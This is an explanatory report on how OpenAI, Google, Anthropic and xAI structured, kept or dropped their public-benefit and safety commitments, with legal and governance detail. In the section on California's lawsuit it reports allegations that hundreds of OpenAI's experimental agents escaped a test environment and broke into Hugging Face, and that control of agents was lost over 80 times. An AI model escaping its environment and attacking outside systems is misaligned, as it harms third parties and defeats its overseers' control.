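In the filings Gioino lists, "safely" appears only in 2022 and 2023, not in every filing before 2024, as she wrote. Although each version since 2016 had included the phrase "safe AI technology", the 2024 version contains neither "safe" nor "safely".

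The edit for 2021 got less attention but may be more informative about the business. It changed OpenAI's aim from helping others build safe AI to building and deploying the technology itself. By then OpenAI had a commercial company and a large investor.

None of these lines is OpenAI's binding purpose. The 2024 line nearly repeats the opening of the 2020 purpose clause, so OpenAI was partly matching its tax form to its certificate. But judging by Delaware's summary of the mission, the 2024 line left out the part about safe development. The words about financial return were in neither the 2015 certificate nor Delaware's summary, so removing them changed OpenAI's public description of itself but left its legal duties mostly the same.

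The older wording could still be evidence in a lawsuit. When the advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) asked California to investigate OpenAI, it relied on the 2017 registration form and called its wording OpenAI's "express purpose". The old forms remain public, but the more recent the disputed conduct, the more weight a judge may give to the newer wording.

The filing for 2024 became public in November 2025, weeks after the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted OpenAI's restructuring. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the missing words and described them in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. He found no evidence of whether California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, knew about the change.

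### Capped profits, 2019

Training large AI models cost far more than donors had given OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, thought AGI might take more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft's total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024.

The subsidiary's design limited what investors could take. Ebrahim gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its initial investment of $1 billion, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's $100 billion cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. OpenAI's leaders thought that possible, which is why they wanted a cap. The nonprofit also kept management control, Microsoft had no seat on its board, and OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's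 technology did not include AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided never to sell AGI.

This arrangement gave the nonprofit full control but very little of the stock, reportedly about 2% in 2023. It also made the charity's work depend on people who hoped to profit from it.

### The board that used its power

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. The directors had the legal right to do so without the investors' agreement. Some investors considered suing, and most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

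Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The directors arguably tried once, in November 2023, but explained it so poorly that outsiders could not tell which values were at stake. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen says OpenAI has acted as an ordinary business since at least that month. The group had already urged Bonta in January 2024 to consider seeking the nonprofit's dissolution.

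The board had authority over the company, but the staff could leave and the investors could stop funding it, so no clause in the certificate could have prevented the reversal. Any later promise that a charity will control an AI company depends on whether the charity could withstand the same pressure.

### The plan to give up control

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion under terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company whose investors could own shares without profit caps. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024.

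Under the plan OpenAI published on December 27, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charity in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a rich minority shareholder with no say over AI development.

In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations told Bonta that OpenAI had let charitable assets flow to private profit. Not For Private Gain argued that the plan violated the certificate and therefore exceeded the corporation's legal powers. It could argue this only because the 2020 clause is about AGI, whereas a charity with the purpose "to benefit humanity" could easily have moved into health care.

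On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Delaware attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter to Bonta's office that the nonprofit had always controlled the business and would continue to, that the new company would have the same mission, and that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit far more to spend. It called the changes part of its "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission".

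Not For Private Gain replied that control through shares was weaker than it sounded, because even a controlling shareholder does not run the company. The old subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of everything else, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests, unless its certificate demands more.

Nonprofit control may also have suited OpenAI's managers because it could help block a takeover. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk, one of its founding directors. If the same people sit on both boards, the nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors protects them from other shareholders.

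### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. The recapitalization closed the next day, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection. The memorandum's 28 numbered paragraphs are the most detailed public record of what the two states obtained.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
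|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | Only the Foundation's board appoints them, and it can also remove them, while the Foundation holds a special class of stock (Class N) | The Foundation's board may give up the stock |
| The company's purpose | The same mission as the Foundation's; on safety and security, directors may consider nothing else, including profit | On other matters they balance the mission against stockholders' interests |
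| Safety and Security Committee | It stays at the Foundation and can order safety measures, up to halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow | An unpublished board resolution of September 2024 defines its powers |
| The OpenAI Charter | The company publishes it as the principles it will use | The company's certificate does not include it |
| Separate boards | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more director serve only the Foundation | Everyone else may sit on both boards |
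| Independent directors | They form a majority of the company's board | That board decides who counts as independent |
| Reporting | A public report at least once a year, and regular meetings with Bonta's office | The memorandum sets no measures of progress |
| Notice | 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes | The state has no veto |

The notice duty covers four events: a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the Class N rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. Bonta's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review them. If it objects, it has to go to the San Francisco Superior Court, whereas the Charity Commission can itself refuse to let the Wellcome Trust make its most important changes.

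The list omits the Foundation's own purpose clause, which the memorandum preserves "as of the Recapitalization". It also does not expressly cover the Foundation giving up its Class N stock, though that would probably count as a change of control. Delaware's condition is broader and vaguer: Jennings will get advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

The Foundation has strong rights if its board wants to use them, including vetoes that the states lack. While the Foundation holds Class N stock, its written approval is needed to change the public benefit article in the company's certificate, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. The company must also give the Foundation staff, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

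Shareholders have some power over the company's board too. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaigners point to a rule in the company's certificate that lets two-thirds of the shareholders remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation began with 26% of the stock, Microsoft with 27%, and employees and other investors with the remaining 47%. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders could remove a director against the Foundation's wishes only if about 90% of their votes went the same way:

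66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%

They would also need Microsoft's votes, since 47% falls well short. The protection weakens as the company issues new shares. If the Foundation's holding fell to 20%, removing a director would take the votes of about 83% of the remaining shares. The Foundation alone would still choose the replacements, but a director who knows that investors can remove her may be more careful about offending them.

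### The Foundation's stake

The memorandum does not specify the nonprofit's percentage stake. It makes the state's consent depend on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the terms. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which makes the whole company worth $500 billion. In January 2025, the press had put the nonprofit's likely stake at only about $30 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

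In exchange, the Foundation lost its claim on all profits above the caps. Outsiders can't tell whether the trade was fair, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the terms of the caps nor the number of shares in the warrant. If the company does only moderately well, 26% is much better than 2% and a remote claim on profits above the caps, but if AGI makes it as rich as its founders once imagined, the public will have given up most of the profits the caps were meant to reserve for it.

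The warrant pays only if OpenAI becomes worth about $5 trillion by 2040. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation, which also houses the safety committee, a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

The Foundation has announced $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", on top of an earlier $50 million fund for nonprofits, but the announcement gave no schedule. The memorandum sets no minimum payout. The 3.5% rule that applies to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute would require about $4.6 billion a year from $130 billion, and at that rate the pledge would last about five and a half years. Like Hughes's institute before 1985, the Foundation has nearly all its wealth in one company with no stock market price. Selling shares would fund more charity but reduce the Foundation's stake in the company.

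According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing and its claim on consumer hardware. It keeps rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Not For Private Gain describes the end of the nonprofit's special authority over AGI as the saddest part of the outcome, because the 2019 company existed to finance that authority.

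### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused its leaders of breaching a charitable trust. The three-week trial in Oakland ended on May 18, 2026. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reported the deciding finding, that Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he sued. The nine jurors were only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their unanimous finding and told the court that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

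The jury did not decide whether Musk's accounts were true, although OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said afterward that it had found them to be "stories, not facts". It also cleared Microsoft because Musk had sued too late, even though his complaint against Microsoft concerned a 2023 investment, according to the Daily Journal. The jurors apparently treated the events since 2019 as one course of conduct that Musk should have challenged near its start.

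In 2021, the profit caps were in place, the nonprofit had full control, and a donor could reasonably have waited to see what happened. By the time OpenAI proposed to give up that control, the period for suing over the first steps had closed. According to Fortune (2026), Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

### The first year under the memorandum

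On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as its second director who does not also sit on the company's board, seven weeks before the deadline for doing so. The other is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. In July, the Foundation had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Nine of its eleven directors serve on both boards and therefore also owe duties to the company's stockholders.

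*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the deal's first anniversary, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement for board control but not its intent. It cites evidence from the Musk trial that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years. The review goes too far when it treats the shorter tax-form line as a change to the nonprofit's mission, and when it says the memorandum imposes a duty to staff the safety committee properly. The memorandum imposes no such duty. It entitles the Foundation to ask the company for people and resources, so a poorly staffed committee would be the Foundation's own choice.

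OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public. The Economic Security Project, part of a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, has urged Bonta to revisit the memorandum before the sale. A listing would bring in many more shareholders who expect growth, but it would also make it easier to sue to enforce the balancing duty. While OpenAI is private, Delaware law requires a 2% holding to sue, about $10 billion of shares at the 2025 valuation. After a listing, $2 million of shares would be enough, which a modest charity could afford.

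### Whether California's lawsuit relies on the undertakings

Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company on November 16, 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The case concerns a two-and-a-half-day attack in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations.

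The suit does not appear to rely on the 2025 undertakings. Its caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, while Bonta signed the memorandum under the law on supervising charities. In the introduction, he accuses OpenAI of putting growth before safety but does not invoke the mission, the safety committee or the memorandum. He could sue on these grounds because both sides had reserved their rights in other litigation.

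The undertakings would have been awkward to use. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but the agents in July were running on unreleased models. The committee also reviews safety practices in "model development", so Bonta could ask what it knew about the test environment. But to win on that ground, he would have to show that Foundation directors had failed in their duties. A nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, regardless of what the directors knew or intended, and the unfair-competition law allows civil penalties.

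One set of allegations overlaps with the memorandum, because OpenAI had agreed to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations". In the complaint, Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public material and a few dozen redacted messages. He also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the meetings the memorandum requires had been working well, his office would probably have known much of this without a subpoena.

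In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) also named the Foundation as a defendant. A charity that controls a company may have to answer for the company's conduct. The public may not welcome this, because any penalty the Foundation pays comes out of money it holds for humanity's benefit.

### Drift or adaptation

Ebrahim argues that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but he is measuring stock ownership, and before 2025 the nonprofit had full control with a stake of about 2%. His stronger objections are that directors who sit on both boards can hardly oversee themselves and that a mission that no longer mentions safety is harder to enforce. He prefers the example of Health Net, a California health insurer. When it became for-profit in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation. An OpenAI foundation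 on that model could pay for safety research without worrying about the company's share price. It would lose the present Foundation's special rights over safety, though its large shareholding would give it other influence.

OpenAI defends the restructuring by pointing out, correctly, that the Foundation still appoints the company's board and now has far more money to spend. But the Foundation kept control because two attorneys general insisted on it. OpenAI's board had announced in December 2024 that it would give up that control, and it reversed the decision while under investigation.

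By the counterfactual test, money motivated every step, as OpenAI acknowledges. But drift, by definition, also requires some harm to the purpose, and the steps differ in that respect. Creating the 2019 company looks like adaptation, because the cost of leading AI research had risen and OpenAI's contracts put the mission above profit, capped investors' returns and denied Microsoft rights to AGI. The December 2024 plan was drift, because it would have given up the nonprofit's authority over AGI to attract investment and left the nonprofit with charitable work that any rich foundation could do.

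The October 2025 deal is harder to classify. Ending the caps and the nonprofit's authority over AGI benefited investors at the expense of the people the purpose is meant to benefit, so those changes count as drift. The Foundation's larger stake and the safety committee's powers could serve the purpose better than the old structure did, if the directors use them. The best evidence that they do would be a profitable release that the committee delayed or stopped, because that decision would cost the company money and reduce the value of the Foundation's shares and warrant.

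## AI pledges in company policy and in a separate trust: Google, Anthropic and xAI

Two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI over its restructuring because it held charitable assets. Google, Anthropic and xAI have always been businesses, so no official had the same leverage over them, and each decided where to put its promises about AI. Google put them in a company policy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also has a policy, and it gave a separate trust the power to elect most of its board. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a legal status that required its directors to consider the public, but dropped it after about fourteen months.

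### Google's list of forbidden uses

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. The principles included a passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue", according to the Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. The passage ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as quoted in TweakTown's *Google backpedals on promise to not create AI for use in weapons*. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

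On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the passage. In the section on responsible development that replaced it, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025).

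Under the old list, an outsider could ask whether a particular contract was for a weapon. Google can follow the process in the new section and still sell the weapon. The section also refers to the user's goals, which for an army may include injuring people, and international law often permits that in war.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the revision in a blog post. They wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. According to Fortune's *Google’s AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025), they also described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments that share their values working together. Rapid change justifies updating a list but doesn't explain why weapons should come off it. The argument about democracies is serious,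 since a democracy whose army lacks good AI may face an army that has it. But Google could have made the same argument in 2018, and the argument also favors selling to a large customer. Fortune (2025) noted that the blog post did not mention the promises Google had removed.

Google is an ordinary company with no public purpose in its charter, so nobody outside the company could sue over the change. Its old motto, "Don't be evil", had no legal force either, although Google printed it in its 2004 investor prospectus.

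Employees had some influence, but they achieved more with it in 2018, when Google let the Maven contract lapse, than after Google deleted the pledge. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly because of the deletion, but Google did not restore the pledge.

### How the trust elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". The clause is about as broad as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's, and every AI developer has its own view of what the key word, "responsible", means.

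Anthropic therefore set up a trust to elect some of the directors who interpret the clause. At the close of an early fundraising round, the company amended its charter to create Class T, a special class of stock that only the trust can hold, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. Since February 2026 it has covered four of the seven seats, one of which needs an additional approval, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

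Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its stock now comes in five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
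| T | The trust (one share) | Election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders choose them as long as they agree. If they disagree, their share of the vote splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' vote, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's protection weakens as OpenAI issues shares. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

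Anthropic's trust has the right to elect a majority of the company's board, but it has not always had a majority in place. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan as the trust's directors on October 7. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors on each side, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. Narasimhan had joined only in mid-April, so the trust's four directors had served together for less than two months.

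### Who the trustees are and what they know

The trust has five positions, and existing trustees fill vacancies by majority vote. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 Lichtenberg named four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
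- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, who joined in October

None of the current trustees of Anthropic's trust has made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano was a trustee until he left for the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". With their backgrounds, the trustees may be better at choosing directors than at judging whether a model is dangerous, so the information they receive matters more.

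The trust gets some of its information through Anthropic's charter. According to loops, the version in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The rest comes through Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), trustees get regular briefings, the full version of each Risk Report, and the criticisms that staff made of it. Anthropic publishes these reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Trustees can also demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers.

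Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether a model is safe enough, and then tell the trust. But if the decision rests largely on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous, so that Anthropic's adds little danger, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both can be right, because the trust can refuse one kind of Risk Report but otherwise has to work through directors it can elect and remove.

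The veto is weakly protected, however, because it comes from the policy, which the board can amend after consulting the trust. If the trustees disliked an amendment, they would have to respond by replacing their own directors.

### How stockholders could change or end the trust

Critics have long argued that the trust can last only as long as its stockholders allow it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online essay, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could apparently rewrite the trust's rules or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Amazon and Google would not count toward that majority because they held no voting shares.

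loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation as it stood in October. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes. The author inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Neither was a separate voting agreement that might affect how the trust uses its votes.

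The filing for the listing has made the likely route somewhat clearer. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic's arrangement appears to give its employees a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023. They may well use it to defend the mission that drew many of them to the company, but their jobs, and often the value of their shares, depend on the company's growth.

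In its filing, Anthropic warns public investors, who hold Class A shares, that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. But the listing made it easier for them to sue over the directors' balancing duty, since holding $2 million of shares is now enough. That was about 22,500 shares at the November 20 closing price.

### Nine versions of the scaling policy

In September 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind.

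Anthropic has issued eight further versions, and keeps a log of the differences. The main ones changed the policy in both directions.

| Version | What Anthropic tightened | What Anthropic loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed testing methods |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help with state weapons programs | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
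| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports; published safety goals; some outside review | The commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust's power to request reviews and approve reviewers | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Disclosure of each redaction in a Risk Report | Full reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff |

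Version 2.0 followed some small breaches. Anthropic (2026) reports on its updates page that it finished one round of tests three days late and skipped some standard techniques in others. The new policy doubled the three-month interval between tests because, Anthropic argued, the deadline encouraged rushed work. The delay was trivial and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but an organization that writes, applies and amends its own rule can always resolve a breach by changing the rule.

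Version 3.0 changed much more. Anthropic attributes the changes to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused and less careful companies did not, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic describes its new safety goals as public targets that are "not hard commitments".

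Anthropic kept a duty to delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor in building a highly capable model. The duty also applies if there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have good safety measures, in which case Anthropic must match them. Neither condition covers a close race against less careful rivals, the situation the company says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. It says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

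Anthropic gave the press a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The two accounts describe the same facts, because Anthropic would lose both influence over safety and revenue if it paused. An outsider can't tell from the argument which loss mattered more. Competition was not new, since Anthropic already had several competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026, governments and other companies had failed to adopt similar rules, which was newer information and a better reason.

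Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might if other developers made no similar commitments. He also accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replying on LessWrong said that employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on what other companies did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders considered the commitment broken.

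Smaller edits since then have affected when the remaining duties apply. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, and one way for a model to qualify is by causing AI progress to double in speed. The policy gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year:

Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

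Doubled speed, or two years' progress in one: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Version 3.4 specifies that the overall pace has to speed up for the threshold to be crossed. If AI tools made research far faster but a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, the pace would stay at 9 times a year and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, which is a coherent aim. The clarification also means that AI could take over much of the research before the review became compulsory.

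### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic also wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, according to MeriTalk.

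Hegseth used two laws, so two courts have reviewed the dispute, and they disagreed. One law covers Defense Department contracts, while the other can apply to contracts across the federal government.

- On March 9, 2026, Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC to review the designation under the broader law.
- On March 26 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the other designation while the case continued.
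- On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation before it, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).
- In late August the California court ruled that its designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On September 25 the appeals court upheld the broader designation by two votes to one.

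On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

The government questions Anthropic's reliability because a military that builds Claude into its work depends on a company that can influence how the model behaves. The majority on the appeals court accepted that this was a security risk. A democratic argument also supports the government's side, since voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but have no say over Anthropic's managers. In April the appeals court also weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

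Lawfare agreed that Claude raised some real concerns about reliability, but argued that the supply-risk designation went beyond what the law authorizes and that the required findings did not hold up. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court the government could stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs. That seems a strong answer to the reliability concern, because not buying Claude would end the government's dependence on it without penalizing anyone else who used it.

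The appeals ruling creates a problem for any developer that wants to limit how governments use its AI, because enforcing a limit requires some continuing control over the model, and the court treated that control as the danger. A company that sold a model outright and kept no control over it would have avoided the court's objection but could not have enforced its limits.

Anthropic's purpose clause did not require the refusal. A board could argue that arming a democracy is responsible, and Hassabis and Manyika made a similar argument at Google. The limits lasted because Anthropic's leaders chose to keep them.

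### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from state records, that xAI had ended that status by May 9, 2024, without announcing it. Less than three weeks after that date, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. The timing suggests the two may be connected, but xAI gave no reason for ending the status.

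When xAI made the change, Musk was already suing OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its public mission. But xAI's money came from investors, not charitable donations, and no attorney general supervises a benefit corporation's purpose as they do a charity's.

Only xAI's stockholders could have objected to the change. Nevada requires two-thirds of their votes to end benefit corporation status, but Musk controlled the company, and investors who disagreed could have been outvoted. The people the status was meant to benefit had no vote and no right to sue.

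It is hard to say what they lost, because the duty to balance interests is lenient and xAI could have met it while making nearly all the same decisions. Public benefit status would have mattered most in a sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Musk's high offer, even if they had doubted he was the right owner (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed such doubts against the price. When xAI bought Twitter, by then called X, in March 2025, xAI's directors no longer had to consider what the deal would mean for the public.

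### What it cost to keep or drop each promise

| Promise | Who could change it | How the public learned of the change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's list of forbidden uses | Management | The text changed on Google's website | Dropping it brought staff protests and opened up military sales |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | The board, after consulting the trust | Anthropic published the new version with its reasons | Dropping it damaged trust among close followers |
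| Anthropic's limits on military use | Management | No change | Keeping them cost defense work and led to two lawsuits |
| The trust's power over Anthropic's board | Apparently the founders and employees together | No known attempt so far | Unknown |
| xAI's benefit status | Stockholders, led by Musk | CNBC found it in state records fifteen months later | No visible cost |

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". By that standard, only Anthropic's limits on military use have passed such a test. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause before it could be tested, saying that the situation the company feared "has not yet arisen".

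The limits may have survived partly because they were narrow. Anthropic refused the military two uses of its models and was willing to sell it all others, while Google had ruled out weapons. Anthropic could also afford the dispute. Its revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the designation was in force. Pausing its most advanced models would have put that growth at risk.

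## Drafting and review devices compared

Google could delete its list of forbidden uses by editing a web page, whereas the Wellcome Trust cannot change its objects without the Charity Commission's consent. How hard a text should be to change depends on how far founders should bind later boards, which people have debated since the nineteenth century.

### Should a founder bind later boards?

Andrew Carnegie, the steel manufacturer, gave his trustees wide discretion. In 1911 he founded the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, to "promote the advancement and diffusion of knowledge and understanding". The first $25 million of his $125 million in initial gifts came with a letter that the foundation catalogues as his *Deed of Gift* (1911). The letter, quoted in Lenkowsky's *The Carnegie Corporation Turns 100* (2011), gave trustees "full authority to change policy or causes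 hitherto aided" whenever they thought it necessary or desirable, and said they would best serve his wishes "by using their own judgment". *MEN OF WEALTH*, a 1935 newspaper article, gives his reason: "Conditions upon the earth inevitably change."

The trustees used this authority while Carnegie was still alive. He was famous for his libraries, more than 2,800 of them, but some towns made little use of theirs. A trustee commissioned a report from a Cornell economist, who recommended "efficient library service" over more construction. In 1917 the foundation stopped paying for library buildings and soon turned to training librarians. James Bertram, a trustee and Carnegie's right-hand man, was furious.

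Later boards went further. In 1972 the foundation paid for a study whose principal author argued for "what other countries usually call socialism". Carnegie had seen philanthropy as a way to protect the American economic system by sharing its gains, but Lenkowsky argues that Carnegie's foundation came to treat that system as the problem. He blames the foundation's reliance on experts, whose outlook changed over the century. The foundation lived on its endowment, so it did not change course for money, and the shift was not mission drift in that sense. Carnegie might still have disliked it more than many cases of mission drift.

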